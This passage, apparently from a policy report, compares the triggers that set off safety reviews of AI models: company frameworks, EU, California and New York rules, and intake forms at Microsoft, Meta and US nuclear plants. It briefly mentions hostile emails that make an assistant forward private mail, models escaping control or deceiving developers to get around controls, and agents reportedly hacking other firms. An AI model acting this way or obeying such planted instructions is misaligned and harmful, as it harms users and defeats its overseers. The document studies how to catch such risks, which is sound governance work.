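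Suppose a company tests a model, and a new ability then emerges between 1.2 and 3.6 times that model's compute. A fourfold rule would not require another test until the ability had fully developed, while a doubling rule would require one partway through. The evidence for such rapid change was thin, however. If an ability took a fivefold rise in compute to emerge, even a fourfold rule would require at least one test while it was emerging. OpenAI has since moved away from the doubling rule. Version 2 requires tests before deployment and, if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, at a point in training that the company chooses.

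Anthropic replaced its own fixed interval in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the policy, the fifth version this year, took effect in July. The policy relies mainly on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months regardless of when it releases models. The report covers every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

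A report may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so a model released the day after the first report's cut-off might not appear in one for about seven months. Anthropic still publishes system cards for new models, and it promises a separate analysis in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and Anthropic then has 30 days after deciding that the model qualifies.

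Those two promises work as escalation triggers, but Anthropic decides when they apply. An employee with access to the training records could have checked whether a model had passed the fourfold mark, but "significantly" has no numerical threshold. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff start using the model, so a slow determination delays the deadline.

Company experts draft each report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment that depends on it can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. If a report's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve it.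 This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out so much that an outside reader couldn't judge its conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, the faster year would bring an 81-fold gain. The trust can also ask for an external review at any time, and Anthropic says it wants to make such reviews normal practice.

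Even a required review may come too late to affect a launch. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. The company hopes that the review will eventually be finished before the board sees the report.

Anthropic's main reason for the new policy is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet. The company now promises to delay development to contain catastrophic risk mainly when it has a clear lead or is confident that its competitors are taking similar care.

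That argument explains why a company might stop promising to pause unilaterally. It does much less to explain why the company would drop a fixed testing interval, since Anthropic could test at every fourfold rise in compute whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's reason for that change is that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The trouble it had with its biology tests supports this. But a company can know when to re-examine a model without knowing exactly which test to use.

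When the new policy came out, Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, warned in *TIME* that without thresholds that a model either has or has not crossed, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Regular reports reduce this risk if each one compares the current models with those of a year or two earlier, but they do little if each finds only a small increase since the last report.

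The new policy is better than the old one in some respects. Each Risk Report must look back at internal deployments that began between reports and consider whether those decisions still seem reasonable. This could reveal misses that a rule that only looks forward can't. At least 200 employees see the full report, so many people could notice if it left out a model they work with. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, which a compute trigger would miss. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

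### Google DeepMind's alerts and safety cases

Google DeepMind has kept the link to test scores. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which corporate bodies must review and approve. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the rule, which lists bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The wording doesn't specify which committee must approve the plan, which could let the company choose the most sympathetic one after seeing the test result.

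Google conducts a second review before deployment. When it published the third version of its framework in September 2025, it said that it reviews a safety case before externally launching any model that has reached a relevant capability threshold. It also extended the review to large-scale internal deployments of models that have reached its thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research.

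The companies worry about different risks when they use models internally. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment when a model is very good at hacking, while Google's review depends on how good the model is at AI research. Anthropic considers both automated research and the risk of sabotage. A model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at research might therefore go through an internal review at OpenAI and not at Google. Either choice is defensible, but it is harder to see why a company would leave one out, since a model that can break out of its environment and one that can train its successors are both dangerous before release.

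| Company and rule | What starts a review | Who decides whether it has happened | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deployments (2025) | A new or changed deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | The Safety Advisory Group, if the scope is unclear | Leadership, which the board can reverse |
| OpenAI, training (September 2026 guidelines) | Any frontier reinforcement learning run | Nobody needs to interpret a score | Any one of the senior reviewers can veto the run |
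| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Four times the effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements | Staff who estimate the gains; the Responsible Scaling Officer could also call for an assessment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every three to six months, plus any significantly more capable or riskier model | Anthropic; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | The chief executive and the officer decide; the board and trust must also approve some reports |
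| Google DeepMind | A score at an alert threshold, or the launch of a model that has reached a capability threshold | Google, from its own tests | Councils approve the response plan; the rule names nobody above them |

All of these rules except OpenAI's training guidelines depend mainly on how capable the model is, so most of them would probably not trigger a review of the email assistant. OpenAI's clause on significant new features comes closest to doing so. Each of the three companies also decides whether its own trigger has been met, and no outsider takes part in that decision.

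### How outside graders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that faulted Google over its safety buffer, graded twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and fell under four headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from lacking practices that a competitor had already put in writing.

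The graders worked from published frameworks, so a company with good internal procedures may score low because it has never described them. Scores can just as easily be too high, since a company can earn marks for a committee that rarely meets. The standard is also demanding, because the older industries developed their methods over decades of accidents and regulation.

Two of the governance criteria are closely related to triggers. One is whether the company has defined escalation procedures for incidents, and the other is whether it has a committee that advises management on decisions involving risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is such a committee. But an incident procedure starts after something has gone wrong, and a company could fully meet both criteria and still have poor coverage.

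## Reviews and reports required by law

The companies wrote the triggers described so far and can change them. Laws in the European Union, California and New York add others, although New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027. (*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, lists Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier AI.) None of the three laws requires a government reviewer to approve a model before launch. Developers assess their own models, and the laws differ on what triggers an assessment, whether the developer must finish it before launch, and who sees the result.

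### Whom the European rules bind

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single calculations by a computer). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in another way.

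The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the compute threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, could cover hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and consider measures based on capabilities. Under the Act, a company whose model crosses the threshold normally faces the full set of duties, not just closer scrutiny.

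Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, access models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

The first cases may concern unreleased models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies about AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and formal investigations could open in December. As written, the Code covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release. But Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, and some argue that its research exemption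 excludes internal testing.

### What starts an assessment in Europe

While developing a model, a company that has signed the Code must run light evaluations, which it can automate, at trigger points it chooses. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer) or affordances (what a model's surroundings let it do, such as use a tool). The company must describe and justify its trigger points in a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. If an evaluation's results are worrying, the company must widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

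The company must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and starts again. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin, which must allow for tests that understate what the model can do.

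This amounts to a compulsory internal review, because the company must reach a decision and then explain to the AI Office how it did so. The Code doesn't prescribe a particular committee, but it offers a safe way to meet its rules on responsibility that includes giving oversight to a board committee or similar body. At least one executive who doesn't also run research or product development must monitor how the company manages risk. That separation should make it harder for a team to classify its own work.

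The company sets out its reasoning in a Model Report, which must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The company therefore has to write some of its own triggers in advance. For example, it might state that the risks are acceptable as long as users approve every message the model sends. A team that later wanted to remove the approval step would find it hard to argue that nothing important had changed.

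After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples are:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, "access to additional tools" or more inference compute
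- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new evidence or better tests suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate

An update requires another full assessment, though the company can reuse the parts that still apply. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish both the assessment and the update before the change reaches the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter as a whole goes "far beyond current industry practices".

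A company's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a model the company has already assessed. To meet that last exception, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known differences that would make it materially more dangerous. OpenAI defended its handling of GPT-4.1 with a similar argument, but the Code requires a company to run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

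### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This legal definition would not have settled the argument over whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, because OpenAI did not publish the compute it used.

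The law requires review only indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to reviewing its risk assessments and protections when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". The company therefore needs some kind of review for both decisions, but it chooses who conducts the review and what result should stop a launch. The law does not define "extensively".

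A company that violates its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The penalty may also encourage lawyers to write vague commitments, using "may" instead of "will", because precise ones are easier to break.

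A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

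Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, so outsiders will not see them.

New York has copied most of these requirements. Its law has the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same duty to describe a review and the same phrase, "substantially modified" (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York is somewhat stricter in places. Developers need the agreement of a new state office to report on internal use less often than every three months, and the office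 can also make rules requiring further reports.

Fines under New York's RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must also file a statement every two years, but it covers matters such as their addresses and owners, not their models' risks. Registration is already open, and on 17 November state Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

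### When an incident starts the clock

The EU Code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", and New York will allow 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

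New York's reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one did. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal determination, as Anthropic could under its 30-day rule for riskier internal models.

The American definition of an incident is narrow, and most kinds require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A model that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone might not count, whereas the EU Code explicitly lists cyberattacks among the breaches that must be reported within five days.

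In Europe, a serious incident or near miss can also trigger escalation, because it may be grounds for a new full assessment. The two states require companies to report an incident but leave the rest of the response to each company's own framework.

### How OpenAI answers these laws

When OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

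The European and California rules and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can cover different models. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would meet the European presumption but not California's definition. A small model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would fall below both legal thresholds even if it were unusually good at hacking, but the Preparedness Framework would apply if the model had a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. A mediocre model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would exceed both legal thresholds but might not come under the Preparedness Framework.

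The governance framework also sets its threshold for harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks OpenAI considers.

On several points, OpenAI commits itself to less than the Code requires:

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Light evaluations | Companies "will" run them at trigger points they have justified | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
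| New tools | An example of a change that can require an updated report | Not mentioned; the examples are further training, riskier integrations and serious incidents |
| Timing of a deliberate change | Assessment and update finished before the change reaches the market | Update follows an assessment, with no stated link to the launch date |
| Six-month update | Can be skipped if capabilities, tendencies and affordances are unchanged | Can be skipped if capabilities have not materially changed |
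| Harmful manipulation | Measurable risk tiers | No tiers described; the approach "remains exploratory" |

The published framework summarizes the one OpenAI prepares under the Code, so the version the AI Office receives may be more specific. If it isn't, several of these gaps would make referrals less likely. Without tiers for manipulation, for example, no test score can show that a model has reached a dangerous level.

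OpenAI applies its framework to internal use "in some cases", and only to risks from models circumventing oversight. California's law gives such circumvention as one example of the internal risks that a company must manage. The law also requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides when a model is "substantially modified", but OpenAI's framework doesn't set out a test for this.

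The framework connects the legal duties to OpenAI's existing review body, the Safety Advisory Group. When OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, it draws on the group's recommendations. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees the process for European purposes.

### A new tool for an old model

The email assistant is a useful test of these rules because the model gains a new tool without further training. Under the EU Code, the company would first check the trigger points it has set. Adding the tool would require light evaluations if one of those points concerns affordances, but not if they all concern training compute.

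The company must then decide whether the tool materially undermines its case for accepting the model's risks. Since the Code mentions additional tools, the product manager can't argue that only retraining counts. But the manager could still argue that leaked email falls far short of a systemic risk. The security engineer might reply that a hostile email could make each assistant forward it, spreading it through millions of accounts. The potential to spread at scale is one of the Code's criteria for a systemic risk, but the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the European market.

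If the engineer persuades the company that the change is material, the company must complete the assessment before launch. The tests must match how people will use the model, including the tools it can access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The team might therefore face a month's delay, which gives it an incentive to call the change immaterial.

If the manager wins, the feature can launch immediately. For one of the company's most capable models, the question should still come up again within six months, because the exception for unchanged models doesn't apply when affordances change. Under OpenAI's wording, which mentions only capabilities, the question might not come up again.

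California's law probably creates no new duty here. The company deployed the model months ago, so it could argue that adding a tool isn't a new decision to deploy it. It must publish a new transparency report only if the model is now "substantially modified", and the company sets the criteria for that in its own framework. Those criteria could include new tools or only further training. New York will also let the developer set the criteria, unless its new office adds a reporting rule for such changes.

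A tool that let the same model scan and attack outside networks would be a much clearer case in Europe, because it relates directly to cyberattacks. In California, the company would still apply its own test for what counts as a substantial modification.

The AI Office can question a European decision afterwards, if it has the staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Companies that sign the Code must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments. The Office can ask to see these records, but they would not include a change that nobody registered.

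## Intake forms and screening questionnaires

Intake forms can flag changes that capability tests would probably miss, such as those involving an email assistant. Microsoft and Meta use these forms to sort projects on a large scale, and American nuclear plants have followed a comparable rule since 1962.

### How a form sorts projects

The project's owner usually fills in the form, because nobody else knows the project as well. Under the simplest rule, a single "yes" to any listed question sends the project to reviewers. Some forms add up points instead, which can miss dangers that come from a combination of features. Suppose a form gives two points each for reading private data, acting without approval and taking in text from strangers, and review starts at seven points. An email assistant that does all three scores six and isn't reviewed, even though the combination makes it dangerous.

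Someone also has to check the answers, because understated risks will go unnoticed if nobody reads the forms that pass. But the form saves little work if a reviewer reads every one closely. The company also needs a way to block launches that have no form, since a team could otherwise avoid review by not submitting one. For example, its release software could require a form number before a feature ships.

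### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft staff must report an AI system they are developing or deploying if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of each:

- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities (a system that prioritises access to healthcare)
- significant physical or psychological injury (a safety alert system in a factory)
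- a restriction of someone's human rights (cameras in public spaces that could limit the right to assemble)

The word "misuse" makes the duty much broader, because the owner has to consider what other people might do with the system. Sensitive uses are only one of Microsoft's categories. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, "restricted" uses are subject to specific limits, and "unsupported" uses are ones that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

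Microsoft's *Governing AI* describes what happens after a case is reported. The Sensitive Uses team in the company's Office of Responsible AI triages the case with the project team and its Responsible AI Champion, a colleague who promotes responsible AI practices within the product group. They work from the project's impact assessment and documentation, and often consult specialists. Especially novel or high-impact cases go to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members include engineers, lawyers and human rights experts. The Sensitive Uses team then sets requirements, beyond the company's standard ones, that the project must meet before it can go ahead.

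This gives the reviewers more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. After a review, Microsoft also declined a deal with a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and patrol car dashboards, because it considered the use premature.

The programme handled over 600 cases between July 2019 and May 2023, almost 150 of them in the last 11 months. By June 2026 the total was over 1,900, including more than 450 in the last 12 months. That leaves roughly 850 for the 25 months in between, or about 410 a year. The yearly total therefore more than doubled after mid-2023 and has since grown slowly. These figures include only cases that teams reported, so they can't show how many sensitive projects went unreported.

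In the year to June 2026, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The Sensitive Uses programme covers other kinds of AI too, so dividing 450 by 2,500 wouldn't give a referral rate. Generative AI accounted for 77% of the programme's cases in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a recent case that closely resembles the email assistant. It is an agent that can send email and manage a calendar from a user's work account, and Microsoft gave it a Sensitive Uses review because it can act on its own. The reviewers identified hostile instructions hidden in the content it reads as among the main risks. Cowork now needs the user's explicit approval for every action that sends or modifies content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released it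 to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

None of the three criteria mentions agents, so somebody at Microsoft must have read them broadly. The company also reviewed Copilot's voice feature in 2024, explaining that voice and audio brought novel risks. Reading the criteria broadly probably catches more dangerous projects than reading them literally. But it also makes referral depend on who reads them, and a product manager in a hurry could reasonably conclude that an email tool doesn't threaten anyone's life opportunities.

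Microsoft has tried to reduce this kind of judgement in its wider reviews of generative AI. Staff now answer "a small set of fact-based questions", and software uses the answers to assign requirements. The company introduced quality control at the same time to check that the assessments fit the product.

### Meta's instant decisions

Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team must verify that it has met those requirements.

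A person still reviews some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback. But according to the internal slide that Allyn and Bond saw, the product team decides whether to request that review. The same team would therefore answer the questions, judge whether its project was unusual enough for a human reviewer, and confirm that it had done what the software required.

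Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", though better automation could streamline reviews. A former executive warned that launching more products with less scrutiny would raise the risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable and thought automated flags could cut duplicated work if humans checked the system.

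Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The internal documents showed that it was also considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true, since even sensitive areas involve many trivial changes. But if the product team decides what counts as novel, the experts will see only the issues that the team recognises as novel and discloses.

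Meta has since gone ahead with automation. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation, and its compliance chief, Michel Protti, said technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the reported cuts at more than 100 people and quoted Protti's memo on replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process.

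By March 2026, Meta was describing a system with more human checking than the slide had suggested. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) says that AI fills in parts of the intake documents, finds the relevant legal requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. In most cases, experts double-check the AI's first pass. Protti doesn't say how many cases they check or how closely, which matters a great deal when there are tens of thousands of reviews a year.

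Two of Meta's other changes partly answer Krieger. Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes privacy as a core part of how the company evaluates its engineering teams. It also says that when existing requirements may not cover a new product, as with some AI products, senior experts triage the critical decisions, and Meta turns their decisions into requirements for later projects. Reusing decisions helps the system handle repeat cases, but it could also hide a new danger in a familiar-looking product, for example if the software treated the email assistant as an approved chatbot plus an approved mailbox.

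The automated code check may be the most useful part of Meta's system. A product manager can describe an email assistant as a drafting tool, but software that checks the code can detect that the assistant has permission to send emails.

### What a nuclear plant may change without asking

A nuclear plant makes too many changes for its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to approve each one in advance. Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.59, the plant can make a change without prior approval unless it meets certain criteria. The plant compares each change with its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it has analysed.

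*Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the current eCFR, starts with a definition that nuclear plants use for screening. A modification, addition or removal is a "change" only if it affects a design function, how staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting a corridor would normally need no further evaluation, but new controls for an emergency cooling pump would. A test or experiment needs evaluation if it would take equipment outside the limits of the plant's design or conflict with the analyses in the plant's safety analysis report.

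If the activity screens in, the plant checks whether it would require an amendment to the technical specifications in its licence. It then evaluates the activity against eight criteria. The plant must get a licence amendment first if the activity would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident the report has analysed
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
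- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- create the possibility of a different type of accident from any the report has analysed
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any the report has analysed
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
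- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analyses

An activity that meets even one criterion needs approval. If it meets none, the plant can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining why it didn't need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The criterion about a different type of accident would work well for the email assistant. Suppose the original safety review considered a chatbot that could only write to its own user. A hostile email that made the assistant forward private mail would be a different type of accident, so the team would need approval however unlikely it thought the attack was. The team could apply this criterion without measuring the model's abilities, but only if the developer had written down which accidents the original review covered.

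Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, acknowledged that the industry's practice in applying the rule differed in some areas from what NRC staff expected. The NRC rewrote the rule two years later. The old version required approval if the probability of an accident "may be increased", which, read literally, covered even a tiny increase. The commissioners had directed that the new version allow "minimal" increases, according to a staff paper, NRC (1999).

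The rewrite also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", the old name for a change that needed approval. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) explains that people had confused whether a change was safe with whether the regulator needed to look at it. An AI team that is sure a feature is safe can easily make the same mistake and answer the form as though no one else needed to review it.

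These documents record disagreements about the rule, which is weaker evidence than a count of changes that plants wrongly cleared. The rule's text also has a gap at the screening step. It requires a written evaluation and a report only for changes, tests and experiments as it defines them. If staff wrongly decide that a modification affects no design function, it isn't a "change" and needn't appear in the 24-month report, so an inspector who read only those reports would never learn of it. Most of those who commented on the proposed definition in late 1998 wanted this kind of screening, with good reason, because without it even trivial additions could need a full evaluation.

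Commenters also asked when a plant could evaluate several related changes together. Splitting a large change into small ones is probably a more serious problem for AI. Under the nuclear rule, the safety report is treated as already including the effects of earlier changes, so each in a series of small increases could look minimal compared with the updated report. An email assistant could similarly gain the ability to draft emails in March, send them in May and forward them automatically in July. A form would catch this more reliably if it compared each version with the last one that reviewers fully assessed.

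An AI company could let a team keep building a feature while reviewers assess it, which would give the team less reason to avoid a referral. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted a similar practice. A nuclear plant may install and test some modifications before getting approval to use them, as long as the installation and tests don't themselves need approval. The plant bears the cost if the NRC refuses approval.

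### One question in two wordings

Compare two questions that a form might include:

- **Vague:** Could this feature cause significant harm?
- **Factual:** Can the system send, delete or buy anything without a person approving that specific action?

Four invented projects show how the wording changes who goes to review.

| Project | Needs review? | Likely answer to the vague question | Answer to the factual question |
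|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that reads email and sends replies | Yes | No, because the owner sees a time-saver | Yes |
| Chatbot that advises on drug doses | Yes | Depends on the owner | No |
| Tool that reorders printer paper | No | No | Yes |
| Spelling checker | No | No | No |

Under the vague question, only the chatbot might go to review, and only if its owner is cautious. The factual question always sends the email assistant to review, along with one false alarm, but it misses the chatbot, which only gives advice. To catch the chatbot, the form needs a second factual question, such as whether people will rely on the system's answers for decisions about their health, money or legal rights. Factual questions can only catch dangers that someone has thought to list, so it's worth keeping one open question for the rest.

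Honest owners of the same product should also give the same answer to the factual question, whereas their answers to the vague question would depend on temperament and how close the launch was. An auditor can check a factual answer against the product's permissions, but will struggle to disprove an owner's claim that a feature couldn't cause significant harm.

Small changes in the wording of a factual question can still change the answer. Cowork can send a message without asking again if the user gave permission in the original instructions. If the question left out the words "that specific action", the owner of a similar product could truthfully answer no, because a person had approved the sending at the start.

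Factual wording can also be too strict, as the nuclear regulator found with "may be increased". "More than a minimal increase" is vaguer and lets plants avoid needless applications, but plants have to explain in writing how they applied it. A company that keeps a vague question on its form could likewise require a written explanation from anyone who answers no.

### Checking the projects that pass

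Reviewers will notice a form's false alarms because they see the projects it refers. To find projects that the form should have referred but didn't, someone has to check those that passed.

| | Microsoft | Meta | Nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the project | The project team reports sensitive uses; software sorts generative AI releases from the team's answers | The product team, with AI that fills in documents and does a first pass | The plant's own staff |
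| Who checks a "no review needed" answer | Quality control on generative AI release assessments | Meta says it audits automated decisions and that experts double-check AI's work | The NRC receives summaries of evaluated changes, which need not include those screened out |
| Work if the project passes | A few questions, then standard requirements | A questionnaire, then the team verifies that it has met the requirements | A written evaluation, unless the activity screens out |
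| Work if it doesn't | Hands-on work with specialists and extra requirements | Manual review | A licence amendment before use |

All three rely on the people who want the change to describe it. The nuclear rule does the most to make them justify answering "no", because a plant must keep its reasons on file and an outside regulator can read them. For changes to the facility itself, the plant must keep those reasons until its licence ends.

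A company can estimate its misses by taking a random sample of the projects that passed and asking an expert, who hasn't seen the form's result, whether each one should have gone to review. Meta's numbers show how large the sample would need to be. The company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, or 21,600 a year. If software alone cleared 90% of them, 19,440 would pass each year without a human reviewer. Suppose 0.5% of those, about 97, should have had one. (The 0.5% is invented, and Meta's experts may check many of these cases.)

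An audit of 400 projects would find two of the misses on average, but it would have a 13% chance of finding none (0.995<sup>400</sup> ≈ 0.13), and managers might then conclude that the form was working perfectly. With 1,000 projects, the chance of finding none falls below 1%. If an audit of *n* projects finds no misses, the company can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3/*n*. For 1,000 projects that limit is 0.3%, which would still allow 58 misses a year.

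A random audit of this size measures the miss rate but finds only about 5% of the misses. To find more, the company could also audit projects whose code doesn't match their answers, such as a "drafting tool" with permission to send email.

The public figures don't show the actual cost per project for any of the three systems. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, another version of the company's page, reports more than $8 billion of investment since 2019 and over 3,000 people working mainly on privacy, but these figures cover building privacy protections as well as reviewing products. The staff time needed for audits is easier to estimate. At ten hours each, 1,000 audits would take 10,000 hours, or between five and six full-time staff working 1,800 hours a year. Adding one hour of work to every form would take 12 staff, so for a company of Meta's size, a serious audit would take less staff time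 than a moderately longer form.

Publishing the audit results would also help outsiders. Meta could answer much of the criticism from its former staff by stating how many automated decisions it audited and how many it found to be wrong. An audit of completed forms would miss every project that never had a form, so the auditors should draw their sample from the company's log of launches.

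## Triggers that fired in 2025 and 2026

AI companies rarely publish audits of cases that didn't set off a trigger, but they have announced several that did. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each strengthened protections for a model that might have crossed a capability threshold, without proof that it had. In 2026, OpenAI halted some of its work on a model called Astra and later cancelled the release of a successor.

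### Stronger protections without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which no earlier Claude model had needed. Anthropic designed these protections for models that cross its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it applied the protections under its rule-out standard.

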